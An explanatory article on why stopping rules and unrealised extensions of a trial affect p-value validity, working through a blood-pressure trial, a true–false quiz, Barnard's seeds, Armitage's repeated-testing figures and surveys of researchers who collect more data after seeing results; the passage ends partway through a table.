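# Counterfactual stopping decisions and the validity of p-values

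## What is a p-value, and why does it depend on results that did not occur?

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how badly a set of data fits a hypothesis, with smaller numbers indicating a worse fit. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1900, Ronald Fisher popularised it in the 1920s and 1930s, and researchers in medicine, psychology and physics still use it to distinguish an apparent effect from chance variation.

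To calculate a p-value, researchers add the probability of the result they observed to the probabilities of more extreme results they did not observe. Which results they include depends on how the study would have gone if the data had come out differently. Two laboratories with identical data can therefore calculate different p-values, both correct, if a different result would have led one to stop and the other to keep collecting data. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1940s, with some regarding it as absurd and others as a drawback they must accept to control errors.

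### A trial of 50 patients

Suppose that 50 patients each take a new blood-pressure drug for one month and a placebo for another, in random order. The researchers record how much lower each patient's pressure was in the drug month, and the average difference is 1.81 mmHg. Suppose too that such differences follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across patients, with a standard deviation that the researchers know to be 10 mmHg.

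The hypothesis under test, the *null hypothesis*, is that the drug has no effect, so that the true average difference is zero. To confront it with the data, the researchers boil the 50 differences down to a single number, a *test statistic*, chosen so that larger values count as more at odds with the null hypothesis. The usual choice here is the average divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average of 50:

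z = 1.81 ÷ (10/√50) = 1.28.

Even if the drug does nothing, z would vary over endless repetitions of the trial, following a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This curve is the *sampling distribution* of the test statistic under the null hypothesis. One tenth of the area under it lies at or above 1.28, so the p-value is 0.10. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only differences in the drug's favour as extreme. A two-sided p-value would also include results at or below −1.28, giving 0.20.

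So a useless drug would produce a z of at least 1.28 in one out of ten such trials. This does not mean the probability that the drug is useless is one in ten. Calculating that probability would require an estimate of how plausible the drug was before the trial, which the p-value calculation does not include.

Researchers who want a yes-or-no decision pick a level α in advance, commonly 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. In this trial, they reject when z is at least 1.645. If the drug is useless, this rule rejects in 5% of trials. The probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is called the *type I error rate*. The observed p-value of 0.10 is above 0.05, so they do not reject. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) call the result of a trial with the same size and p-value "promising but not conclusive".

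The p-value depends on what counts as a repetition of the trial. The bell curve for z is the right one if every repetition would also enrol 50 patients and then end, whatever the results looked like along the way. That assumption is a *sampling plan*, a rule that specifies what data the researchers collect and when they finish, however the data turn out. The *stopping rule* is the part of the plan that determines, using only the data so far, whether to stop or continue. Chugg and colleagues give as examples stopping after five observations, stopping once two outcomes have exceeded 1, and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. The rule in the blood-pressure trial is to stop after 50 patients, regardless of the data.

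### Two definitions

Textbooks define the p-value as a tail probability. Write x for the data that the researchers obtained, X for the random data that the same plan could yield under the null hypothesis, and S for the test statistic. Then

p(x) = P(S(X) ≥ S(x)).

Sometimes the null hypothesis covers several probability distributions, for example if it allows the drug to be harmful as well as useless. The p-value is then the largest tail probability under any of those distributions.

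The other definition, which Chugg and colleagues adopt, drops the tail and keeps only a guarantee. A number T computed from the data is a p-value if, under the null hypothesis,

P(T ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.

A number with this property is a *valid* p-value. Someone who rejects the null hypothesis whenever T is at most 0.05 will reject it at most 5% of the time when it is true, and the same holds for 0.01 or any other level fixed in advance.

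The textbook number always has this property. To see why, let G(s) stand for P(S(X) ≥ s), the chance under the null hypothesis that the test statistic reaches s. The textbook p-value is G evaluated at whatever S turns out to be. Now fix a level α. As s increases, G(s) can only fall or stay level, so the p-value is at or below α exactly when S lies beyond some cutoff c. There are two cases, depending on whether the cutoff itself is far enough out:

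- If G(c) ≤ α, the event "p ≤ α" is the event "S ≥ c", whose probability is G(c), and that is at most α.
- If G(c) > α, the event "p ≤ α" is the event "S > c". Its probability is the limit of G(s) as s comes down towards c from above. Each of those values is at most α, so the limit is too.

If no value of S is extreme enough, the event has probability zero and the guarantee holds trivially. When the null hypothesis contains several distributions, the p-value is the largest of their tail probabilities, which is at least as large as the tail probability under the true distribution. Using the largest cannot make the p-value more likely to fall below α, so the guarantee still holds.

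For a smooth statistic such as z, the cutoff can be set exactly where G equals α, so the guarantee holds with equality. If the drug is useless, p ≤ 0.10 in exactly 10% of trials and p ≤ 0.05 in exactly 5%. A p-value is *sharp* if this equality holds at every level, but a valid p-value need not be sharp. An analyst who doubles a sharp p-value still reports a valid one. At the 0.05 level, the analyst will then reject only 2.5% of the time when the drug is useless, but will miss more real effects. A p-value that is always 1 is also valid, but it can't be used to detect any effect.

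Under the second definition, validity is a property of the whole rule that turns possible data into reported p-values. Nobody can check it by looking at one p-value, or even one data set, because the inequality involves a sum over every data set the study might have produced.

### How unobserved results enter

The calculation needs a tail because the probability of the exact result under the null hypothesis is a poor test of that hypothesis. Every detailed result is improbable. A fair coin thrown 1,000 times lands heads exactly 500 times with a probability of only about 0.025, though no other count could agree better with fairness. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, pointed out in the 1948 edition of *Theory of Probability* that if improbability alone were the criterion, every hypothesis would fail. Adding up the tail solves this problem,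 since a count of 500 or more is not improbable, but the tail consists mostly of results that did not occur.

A small table makes the consequence visible. A measurement can take the values 1 to 6, with high values counting against the hypothesis under test. Two candidate null hypotheses, f and g, assign these probabilities:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under f | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
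| Probability under g | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The measurement is 5, which has probability 0.03 under both hypotheses. The p-value also includes the probability of 6, so it is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 under f and 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 under g. At the 0.05 level, an analyst rejects f but not g, only because the two hypotheses give different probabilities to 6, an outcome that did not occur.

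Worse, the difference seems to be in the wrong direction. A 6 was more likely under g and no 6 appeared, yet g is the one that is not rejected. Jeffreys objected that tail-area tests can reject a hypothesis that may be true "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". He called the procedure "remarkable" and thought that the absence of those results might more reasonably count in the hypothesis's favour.

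Jeffreys granted that p-values supply a standard that "works reasonably well in practice". He thought this was because researchers had learned from experience that estimated effects smaller than about twice their standard error tend to shrink as data accumulate, while effects beyond three standard errors usually last. One can express that rule of thumb through the height of the bell curve at the observed value, without using the tail area. At two standard errors the height is e⁻², or about 14% of the peak, and at three it is e⁻⁴·⁵, about 1%. The height depends only on the hypothesis and the observed value. For the blood-pressure trial, at z = 1.28, it is 44% of the peak, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

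The table compares two different hypotheses, f and g, so a defender of the p-value can reply that it is not very surprising for a test to treat them differently. The next example holds the hypothesis fixed, so that reply does not apply.

A student takes a true–false quiz and gets 9 of 12 questions right, with the third mistake on the last question. The null hypothesis is that the student is guessing, so that each answer is right with probability ½. Suppose first that the examiner had planned to ask 12 questions. The results at least as good as the observed one are 9, 10, 11 or 12 right answers. There are 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong over 12 questions, of which 220 contain exactly 9 right answers, 66 contain 10, 12 contain 11, and one contains 12:

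p = (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073.

Suppose instead that the examiner had planned to keep asking until the third mistake, and that this happened to come at question 12. A better student would have lasted longer, so the more extreme results are now quizzes of 13 questions, 14 questions and so on without limit. For the third mistake to fall on question n, two mistakes must lie somewhere among the first n − 1 questions, and question n must be a mistake. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 ways to place those two, and each complete pattern has probability 1/2ⁿ. Summing from n = 12 upwards gives

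p = 55/4096 + 66/8192 + 78/16384 + … = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

The infinite sum can be checked by counting patterns of right and wrong answers over the first 11 questions. The third mistake comes at question 12 or later exactly when those 11 questions contain at most two mistakes, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 patterns.

The student's sequence of answers is the same with either plan, and its probability under the null hypothesis is 1/4096 in both cases. Yet at the 0.05 level, only the examiner with the second plan rejects guessing. People who accept the likelihood principle, which ties evidence to how probable the observed data are under each competing hypothesis, consider this enough to condemn the p-value.

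Demortier's *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments* gives a particle physics version of the quiz example, in which 9 of 12 observed decays of a rare particle go one way and 3 go another. A physicist who had planned to record 12 decays cannot reject an even split at the 5% level, but one who had planned to stop at the third decay of the less common kind can reject it.

### The frequentist answer

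Frequentists interpret probability as a frequency over repeated use of a method. They answer that an error rate describes a procedure, and a procedure has to deal with every result that could occur. In the blood-pressure trial, for example, the rule "reject if z reaches 1.645" has a 5% error rate because the values of z from 1.645 upwards have a total probability of 5%. The rule has this error rate even though the researchers obtained a z of 1.28, which is not one of those values.

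On this reading, the numbers don't contradict each other. An analyst who rejects whenever the outcome in the table is 5 or 6 will wrongly reject f 4% of the time and g 6% of the time. Someone who has promised to keep errors to 5% can use that rule against f but not against g, because sixes are more common under g. Similarly, in the quiz, the rule "reject guessing if at least 9 of 12 answers are right" wrongly rejects guessing for 7.3% of guessers, while "reject guessing if the third mistake comes no earlier than question 12" does so for 3.3%. The error rates differ because these are different procedures, even though both can produce the same set of answers.

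Demortier states the position as two requirements. First, users of a statistical procedure should, in the long run, be right at least as often as they report being. Second, the set of imaginary repetitions behind the calculation must account for "all elements of chance and all elements of choice" in the real experiment. The choices include how the experimenters decide when to stop. If the calculation omits any of these elements, the reported error rate will be for a different experiment.

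Calculating the error rate of Jeffreys's alternative also requires counting results that did not occur. A true hypothesis would fall beyond his two-standard-error line about 4.6% of the time, a figure found by adding the probabilities of all the results in the two tails beyond that line.

It is less clear whether an error rate is what a reader of one finished study wants to know. The 3.3% and the 7.3% are both correct, but someone who asks how strongly these twelve answers count against guessing may expect a single figure. Some frequentists don't try to answer that question. Chugg and colleagues point out that strict followers of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who built the theory of tests around error rates, treat a p-value as an input to a decision, not as a measure of evidence. The objection applies to the more common practice of reading it as both. Demortier, who defends the frequentist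 requirements, still finds it "somewhat ironic" that people who start from an objective idea of probability end up with results that depend on what the experimenter was thinking.

### Barnard's seeds and the debate of 1959

The British statistician George Barnard had raised the difficulty a year before that edition of Jeffreys's book, in a setting without a stopping rule. In *The Meaning of a Significance Level*, Barnard (1947) argued that a significance level is a probability and so needs a reference class, a set of cases over which to calculate it. He adapted an example from a letter by Fisher to show that the usual choice of class, repetitions of the experiment, can be ambiguous.

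Ten chrysanthemum seeds come from a bag that holds only white-flowering and purple-flowering kinds. Nine grow, and all nine are white. If the bag holds the two kinds in equal proportions, the chance that nine plants all have the same colour is 2/2⁹ = 1/256, or 0.39%. But a true repetition would start from ten seeds, and all ten might grow, or only six. Barnard therefore let each seed grow with an unknown probability. He counted two outcomes as at least as strong evidence against equal proportions as the observed one, namely nine plants of a single colour and ten plants of a single colour. Their combined probability depends on the unknown chance of growth, and is at most about 0.24%.

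For Barnard, the right figure depends on why the tenth plant died, even though the nine white flowers are the same in every case. If the bag contained some dead seeds, the number that grow is part of the chance process under study, and the answer is 0.24%. If the statistician trod on the plant while running for a bus, a repetition would include a warning to be careful, so the experiment in effect had nine seeds and the answer is 0.39%. If a soil pest killed the plant, the answer depends on whether pest attacks are a steady source of chance or something that growers might one day predict and prevent. When in doubt, Barnard would use the larger figure.

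Barnard thought the gap between the two figures was negligible in practice, and expected somewhat larger gaps in similar cases. Later writers, including Chugg and colleagues, trace the criticism of p-values to his 1947 work. The seed paper is milder than that suggests. In it, Barnard looks for the proper reference class for each kind of experiment and finds one for most of them. In the same period, he made the more radical suggestion that the stopping rule is irrelevant to what the data show.

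Statisticians were divided over that suggestion by July 1959, when a group of them met in London for the seminar recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), which Barnard edited with David Cox. Dennis Lindley, who sided with the Bayesians, challenged the other speakers to say whether any of them still wanted the stopping rule to affect their estimates. In reply, Peter Armitage, who designed medical trials, agreed that likelihood ratios ignore the stopping rule but considered this a flaw. If a man deliberately stopped once the data were far enough from his hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

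Barnard had meanwhile retreated to the view that the stopping rule is irrelevant when researchers are choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but relevant when they are asking whether data agree with a single hypothesis and nobody has yet specified the alternatives. His example was a researcher who vows to keep testing for extrasensory perception until reaching a significance level of one in ten thousand. If Barnard knew of the vow, he would ignore the score and look at how long the researcher took to reach that level. He would consider the evidence very weak if it took a long time.

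Barnard's change of mind surprised Leonard Savage, the leading Bayesian at the meeting. Savage had learned the principle from Barnard in 1952, when he thought it "so patently wrong", but now found it "so patently right". He recalled Barnard's original argument that the design of an experiment that can stop early is whatever the experimenter intended, which people judging the result cannot know because it is "locked up inside his head". Savage had never been comfortable with that argument, and asked how Barnard could accept it and still apply the principle only sometimes. Barnard answered that the argument had only ever covered the choice among specified hypotheses.

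Frequentists have since disputed that private intentions are the issue. *George Barnard's birthday* (2017), a post on a blog devoted to error statistics, argues that an inference is unwarranted when the researcher kept trying until the result was significant, which is an action rather than an intention. This is a good reply in Armitage's case, where the researcher did look at the data repeatedly. It less clearly applies to the student with 9 right answers out of 12, because a record of the questions and answers would look the same under either plan.

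### Optional stopping and optional continuation

Armitage worried about *optional stopping*, which means deciding when to end a study based on the data collected so far. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will reject a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time. With no limit on the number of looks, the researcher is certain to reject it eventually. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a study used optional stopping. Chugg and colleagues imagine a study with the observations 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The researchers may have planned to collect five observations or to stop at the first two 1s in a row, or a manager may have stopped the study because the p-value already looked small enough.

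In *optional continuation*, researchers analyse a completed batch of data as planned, and then someone decides, based on the result, whether to collect another batch that may never have been part of any plan. For example, a promising trial of 50 patients might attract money for 30 more. This is mathematically similar to optional stopping, since in both cases the amount of data collected depends on the data themselves. However, a researcher who stops optionally may have a rule that can be written down and analysed. The decision to continue often falls to a funder, a manager or another research group, who had no rule in mind when the first batch came in and may not have known there would be a decision to make.

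## What happens to the error rate when a promising trial is extended?

Chugg and colleagues use the 50-patient trial to show how optional continuation affects a p-value. The trial's p-value of 0.10 is above the researchers' 0.05 significance level, but their manager finds the result encouraging and pays for another 30 patients. The researchers then have two batches of data and must decide what to do with them.

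The obvious step is to combine all 80 patients and calculate a *pooled p-value*, as if the plan had been to enrol 80 from the start. In *Many Problems with P-values*, a set of lecture slides from VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, Grünwald describes several research groups testing the same medication in turn. He reckons that people pool such results "more often than not", and he calls this p-hacking, a common name for analysing data in ways that make a small p-value more likely. How much pooling raises the error rate depends on which results lead to an extension, and for a simple test it can be calculated exactly.

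### Two chances to reject

Write z₁ for the test statistic from the first 50 patients and z₂ for the one from the 30 new patients alone. In the blood-pressure trial, the statistic for all 80 patients is a weighted sum of the two:

z = √(50/80) z₁ + √(30/80) z₂ = 0.791 z₁ + 0.612 z₂.

If the drug does nothing, z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the same bell curve as before. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the pooled z also follows that curve. A team that always enrolled 80 patients and rejected the null hypothesis when the pooled z reached 1.645 would therefore have a type I error rate of 5%.

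The team in the example did not always enrol 80 patients. If the first 50 had given a p-value of 0.05 or less, the researchers would have stopped and announced that the drug works. They only needed more patients because the first batch fell short. Write p₁ for the p-value of the first batch, and call the set of first results that lead to more data the *continuation region*. The team can reject a true null hypothesis in two ways, which cannot both happen in the same trial, so

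type I error rate = 0.05 + P(the team extends the trial and the pooled p-value is at most 0.05).

The first term is already 5%. Grünwald points out in the slides that the total is therefore above 5% if an extended trial has any chance of ending in rejection.

The second term takes a little more work. Start with the result that the researchers obtained, z₁ = 1.28. For the pooled z to reach 1.645, the new patients must supply

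z₂ ≥ (1.645 − 0.791 × 1.28) ÷ 0.612 = 1.03.

The first 50 patients averaged 1.81 mmHg in the drug's favour, and the next 30 must average at least 1.88 mmHg for the combined result to be significant. If the drug has no effect, the chance of this is about 15%. The chance falls as p₁ rises, from 29% when p₁ is just above 0.05 to 5.5% at 0.20 and 0.4% at 0.50.

To get the overall probability, average these chances over all the first results in the continuation region, weighting each by the height of the bell curve there. Suppose the manager pays for an extension whenever p₁ is above 0.05 but no higher than 0.20, which means a z₁ between 0.842 and 1.645. Writing φ for the bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point, the second term is

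∫ φ(z₁) [1 − Φ((1.645 − 0.791 z₁)/0.612)] dz₁, from 0.842 to 1.645, ≈ 0.020.

The type I error rate is therefore about 7.0%. If the manager pays for an extension after every non-significant result, the integral starts from minus infinity and comes to 0.026, for a rate of about 7.6%. The same calculation, split up by the first p-value, shows where the extra errors come from:

| First p-value | Share of trials of a useless drug | Chance that the pooled p-value is at most 0.05 | Added to the error rate |
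|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 5% | 21% | 1.0 points |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | 9% | 0.9 points |
| above 0.20 | 80% | 0.7% | 0.6 points |

Most of the increase in the error rate comes from extending trials that narrowly miss significance. A manager who also extends hopeless trials spends far more money but adds only about half a percentage point to the error rate, because 30 more patients can rarely make a poor result significant.

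A single extension at this level cannot raise the error rate above 9.75%. The pooled result shares 50 of its 80 patients with the first result, so the two tests tend to agree. If the second batch were enormous, the first would barely affect the pooled result, and the pooled test would be like a separate test on fresh data. The error rate would then approach the limit of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Adding honest data to honest data can create errors because the team extends a trial only when its first result is not significant. If the team also enrolled another 30 patients in the trials of a useless drug that reached significance at 50, slightly more than half would lose their significance, because the new data would dilute the lucky streak in the first batch. In a trial with a fixed size of 80, these losses exactly balance the 2.6 points gained from trials that were not significant at 50. The manager's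 team stops the significant trials at 50, so no losses offset its gains.

### Any method that has already spent its 5%

Methods other than pooling can have the same problem. Chugg and colleagues consider any method that reports p₁ if the trial stops and some other number, p′, if it continues. They argue that if p₁ is a sharp p-value and p′ is always less than 1, the reported number cannot be a valid p-value. Grünwald, retelling the example in a magazine article, adds that such a number "tends to exaggerate the evidence".

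The general claim is too strong as worded. The researchers could collect the 30 extra patients, ignore them, and report p₁, which would be less than 1 and still valid because it is the p-value they would have reported without the extension. For p′ to be valid at level α, the trials that continue must produce a p′ at or below α no more often than they would have produced a p₁ at or below α. The manager's trials continue only when p₁ is above 0.05, so a valid p′ can never be 0.05 or less, and the extension can't be used to reach significance at that level.

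This is a hard restriction for a team that extended the trial in order to reach significance. Grünwald reports the common reply that p-values were never meant for optional continuation and that people should not use them there. The reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves the team with no p-value for its 80 patients. The team could test the 30 new patients alone, since z₂ has its usual distribution whatever happened in the first batch. That test would be valid if the team committed to relying on it and ignored the first test, but this would discard five eighths of the data.

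### Fisher's method of combining p-values

Fisher's method combines the p-values from independent studies without pooling their raw data. It adds up the negative logarithms of the p-values, which is equivalent to multiplying the p-values. This might seem to solve the problem for the manager's team, who could combine p₁ from the first 50 patients with p₂ from the next 30.

If the null hypothesis is true and both p-values are sharp, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that their product is at most some small number k has two parts. If p₁ is itself at most k, the product is certain to be small enough, and this contributes k. If p₁ is larger than k, then p₂ has to be at most k/p₁, and adding up k/p₁ over all values of p₁ from k to 1 contributes k ln(1/k). So

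P(p₁p₂ ≤ k) = k + k ln(1/k).

This equals 0.05 when k is about 0.0087, so Fisher's method rejects at the 5% level when the product of the two p-values is at most 0.0087. With p₁ = 0.10, the new patients would need a p₂ of 0.087 or less.

The derivation lets p₁ take any value from 0 to 1 and assumes a second batch in every case. As Chugg and colleagues explain, the method requires researchers to combine both batches whatever they observe in each. The manager's trial breaks this requirement because it has no second batch when p₁ is 0.05 or less. When both batches always exist, the 5% error rate consists of 2.4 percentage points from trials where p₁ was at most 0.05 and 2.6 from trials where it was higher. The first figure is below 5 because a poor second batch can cancel a good first one. For example, a p₁ of 0.04 followed by a p₂ of 0.60 gives a combined p-value of 0.11. In the manager's trial,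 a p₁ of 0.04 would end the trial, so no second batch could cancel it.

When the team stops at p₁ = 0.04 and declares success, no second batch can cancel anything. Trials with p₁ at or below 0.05 then contribute the full 5 points. If the team extends all the others and applies Fisher's method, they still contribute

0.0087 × ln(1/0.05) = 0.026,

which brings the total to 7.6%, about the same as pooling. If the team extends only when p₁ is between 0.05 and 0.20, the extra term is 0.0087 × ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.012, and the total is 6.2%. Fisher's method does somewhat less harm than pooling with this continuation region, but it is invalid in both cases, for the same reason.

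### More than one extension

A manager who has paid for one extension may pay for another. Before computers were common, it was hard to calculate how repeatedly testing a growing data set would affect the error rate. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked this out for data following binomial, normal and exponential distributions. Among other things, they wanted to know the chance of a significant result within the first 50 tests, and whether the error rate becomes noticeably high only after a very large number of tests.

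The table gives the standard figures, from their paper and later tables, for two-sided 5% tests on normal data at equally spaced looks. At each look, the researcher tests all the data collected so far and stops if the result is significant. The last column gives the figures if each test instead used entirely new data.

| Number of looks | Chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis | Same number of tests on separate data |
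|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

The error rate rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total data and later looks mostly repeat earlier ones. Klim McPherson again gave the error rate for ten looks as nearly 20% in a 1974 article that used simpler mathematics, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Researchers who decide on their looks in advance can use a stricter threshold at each one to bring the overall error rate back to 5%.

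The error rate depends on the kind of data. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) re-created the binomial results of Armitage and colleagues by simulating 10,000 runs of fair coin tosses for each maximum length and testing after every toss. At a nominal 5% level, about 17% of the runs had rejected fairness by 50 tosses, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150. The 50-toss figure is about half the one for 50 looks at normal data because tests on a handful of coin tosses are conservative. Even five heads in a row has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so none of the first five looks can reject fairness.

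### Sampling until the result is significant

The error rate in the table can keep rising towards 100%. The weighted sum from the manager's trial also explains why a researcher who keeps extending a trial until the result is significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, whatever fixed significance level they use.

Suppose a researcher using a two-sided 5% test looks again each time the total sample has grown a hundredfold. At each look, the new z gives the old data a weight of √(1/100) = 0.1 and the fresh data a weight of √(99/100) = 0.995. If no earlier look was significant, the previous z was between −1.96 and 1.96. The chance that the new z is significant is lowest when the previous z was exactly 0, and even then it is about 4.9%.

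At each of these looks, the researcher has at least a 4.9% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, however badly the previous looks went. The chance of failing m more times in a row is therefore at most 0.951 to the power m, which approaches zero as m grows. Extra looks in between can only make rejection come sooner. A stricter test lowers the chance per look, but never to zero, so it delays rejection without preventing it.

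The delay can be very long. With hundredfold steps, this bound does not guarantee a 50% chance of a false rejection until the fourteenth look, when the sample is 10²⁶ times its original size. More frequent looks raise the error rate with far fewer observations, but the rise is still slow. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, simulated 10,000 experiments comparing two identical populations, starting with samples of 8. If a result was not significant, the simulated laboratory added 4 more observations and tested again, up to a maximum of 1,000. The first test gave a false positive in 495 experiments (5%). By the end, 4,262 experiments (43%) had given one.

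Reinagel, a neurobiologist, considers these laboratories "unrealistically industrious and stubborn". If the observations came from mice, more than half of them would have tested 1,000 mice before giving up. In three quarters of the runs, the laboratory at some point saw a p-value above 0.9 and continued testing.

Long searches for significance also end with small estimated effects. In the blood-pressure trial, a two-sided test with 50 patients reaches the 5% level when the average difference is 2.8 mmHg. With 10,000 patients, 0.2 mmHg is enough, and few doctors would care about a difference that small. Readers who check the estimated effect as well as the p-value would not be very impressed by such a result. Checking the effect doesn't help with short searches, where it looks as large as in any other small trial.

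Reinagel also simulated a more restrained laboratory, which starts with samples of 8 and adds 4 at a time, up to a maximum of 32, only while the p-value is at least 0.05 and less than 0.10. Its false positive rate was 6.25%. The manager's trial with the same window has a similar rate of 6.0%, which comes from adding only the first row of the table of near misses to the original 5%. Reinagel explains that the increase has to be modest because only experiments in the window can add false positives, and fewer than half of them should become significant. Without a real effect, new data are more likely to pull the result back towards zero than to push it further away.

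The restrained laboratory also found more real effects. When the two populations differed by one standard deviation, the first test detected the difference 46% of the time, and the procedure with extensions detected it 58% of the time. Some of that gain comes from accepting more false positives and using more data. But a fixed design with samples of 9 and a 6.25% significance level detected the difference 56% of the time, so the extensions did slightly better even on equal terms. Reinagel concludes that adding data can be disastrous or benign, depending on the decision rule.

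This defence is fair for a laboratory that really follows the restrained rule. The 6.25% would not apply to a laboratory that usually stops at 0.10 but would have made an exception for a favourite hypothesis at 0.12. Even with the benefit, the final p-value is not valid at face value, because a laboratory that reports 0.05 has still used a procedure with a higher error rate.

### How often researchers do this

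Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) produced the best-known figure for how many researchers check their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities a survey about ten questionable research practices, including this one, and 2,155 responded. Among those given the ordinary version of the survey, 56% admitted to having done this, as did 58% of those given a version designed to reward honesty. In that version, the researchers promised to donate more to charity if a scoring formula rated the answers as more truthful. The formula compared people's answers about themselves with their guesses about their colleagues.

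The reward for honesty made little difference to how many respondents admitted to collecting more data after looking at the results, perhaps because few saw anything to hide. Those who admitted to it rated it 1.79 on average, on a scale where 2 meant that it was defensible. By contrast, admissions of stopping early because the desired result had appeared rose from 16% to 23% with the reward. John, Loewenstein and Prelec also combined the admissions with respondents' guesses about how common each practice was and how many people would admit to it, which gave a higher estimate, 72%, for collecting more data.

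It is easy to read too much into these percentages. Only 36% of the psychologists responded, and a third of those who started did not finish. Anyone who had done it even once in their career could answer yes, whether or not they had disclosed it or corrected the p-value. When the same team asked 133 people at a conference how often they had used various questionable practices, 64% of those who admitted to one chose "once or twice". The original question was also about deciding *whether* to collect more data, so someone who looked and then decided to stop could truthfully say yes. That person's decision rule matters too, as the manager's trial shows, but a reader might assume that the 56% had all added data.

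Attitudes may have become stricter since 2012. *The psychological reality of the learned “p < .05” boundary* (2024) includes a survey that asked 36 graduate students how often the same practice is acceptable. Twenty answered "never", eleven "rarely", four "sometimes" and one "often". The comparison is rough, because the students were judging the practice in general and the psychologists in 2012 were judging their own past conduct.

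Later surveys have covered more countries and fields. In *Questionable Research Practices*, Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues (2026) pooled 20 surveys, including the 2012 one, with 296 separate admission rates. To make the surveys comparable, they had to use the percentage of people who had used a practice at least once, which they call a very imperfect measure of how common it is. This percentage also doesn't measure the effect on published results. People tended to admit most often to practices that are ambiguous or sometimes justified, and the researchers suggest that the most common practices may not be the most damaging. That fits the arithmetic for a single extension after a near miss, which adds a percentage point or two to the error rate, but not the arithmetic for a long search.

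In a newer survey, *Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026) analysed answers from 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe, collected in late 2024. Respondents reported how often they had engaged in each of a list of practices in the past three years, from "never" to "always". One item for quantitative researchers described extending data collection, or manipulating data selection, "with the specific intent of obtaining statistically significant results". This is narrower than the 2012 question because it specifies a motive, but broader because it includes a second practice. Across all the practices, the average answer was between "never" and "rarely", and 29% of respondents had done at least one of them often or always. So at most 29% of the whole sample often extended data collection in this way, and the share is probably much lower, since the list also included more routine lapses such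 as citing papers without reading them. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (2024), a survey across several countries, likewise found that involvement in questionable practices was widespread but not systematic.

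## Can an extension that never took place make a p-value invalid?

Chugg and colleagues follow the extended trial with a variation in which the researchers enrol no extra patients. They again have 50 patients and a p-value of 0.10, but this time they tell their manager only that the result is "promising but not conclusive". The manager offers to pay for another 30 patients, and the researchers start to worry because they know an extension can affect the error rate. Then the manager hears the actual p-value and withdraws the offer. In Grünwald's retelling, the manager had taken "promising" to mean a p-value closer to 0.05 than to 0.10.

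The trial enrolled 50 patients and ended as planned, and the planned analysis gave a p-value of 0.10. If those patients had done somewhat better, however, the manager would have paid to extend the trial to 80. Chugg and colleagues ask whether the researchers should be relieved, and answer with "an emphatic no". They say the fact that the manager would have extended the trial is enough to make the p-value invalid, provided that it was sharp to begin with. The 30 extra patients are a *counterfactual continuation*, a batch of data that the researchers did not collect but would have collected if the first batch had come out differently.

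An extension that never took place can make a p-value invalid for the same reason that an actual one can. Validity depends on every way the trial could have gone, including those in which the manager pays for an extension and the researchers report a different number instead of the first p-value, p₁. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of a significant result at 50 patients is already 5%, so if an extended trial can also end with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less, the total chance of such a report exceeds 5%.

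To quantify this, we need to know which first results would have persuaded the manager to pay and what the researchers would have reported afterwards. The story leaves both open, so suppose that the manager would have paid for any p₁ between 0.05 and 0.08, which fits Grünwald's version, and that the researchers would then have reported the pooled p-value for all 80 patients.

### Two sums

The sum for a report of 0.05 or less has the same two parts as for an actual extension:

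P(report ≤ 0.05) = P(p₁ ≤ 0.05) + P(0.05 < p₁ < 0.08 and pooled p ≤ 0.05)
= 0.050 + 0.007 = 0.057.

The second term comes from the 3% of trials of a useless drug in which p₁ lands in the manager's window. In those trials, the chance that the pooled result is significant falls from 29% at the lower end of the window to 19% at the upper end. It averages about 23%, so the second term is 23% of 3%, or 0.7%. The total of 5.7% is above 5%, so the procedure fails.

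But the researchers did not report 0.05. They reported 0.10, and the sum for that level has three terms:

P(report ≤ 0.10) = P(p₁ ≤ 0.05) + P(0.08 ≤ p₁ ≤ 0.10) + P(0.05 < p₁ < 0.08 and pooled p ≤ 0.10)
= 0.050 + 0.020 + 0.013 = 0.083.

If the manager had offered no money, all the trials in the window would have counted towards this total, adding 3 percentage points. With the money, each of these trials adds 30 patients, which dilutes its good first results. Only 45% of the extended trials still have a pooled p-value of 0.10 or less, so they add 1.3 points. A useless drug therefore produces a report of 0.10 or less in 8.3% of trials, below the 10% limit for a valid p-value. If anything, the observed 0.10 slightly understates the evidence against the null hypothesis.

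The same calculation at other levels gives this table:

| Level α | Chance of a report at or below α if the drug is useless |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.04 | 4.6% |
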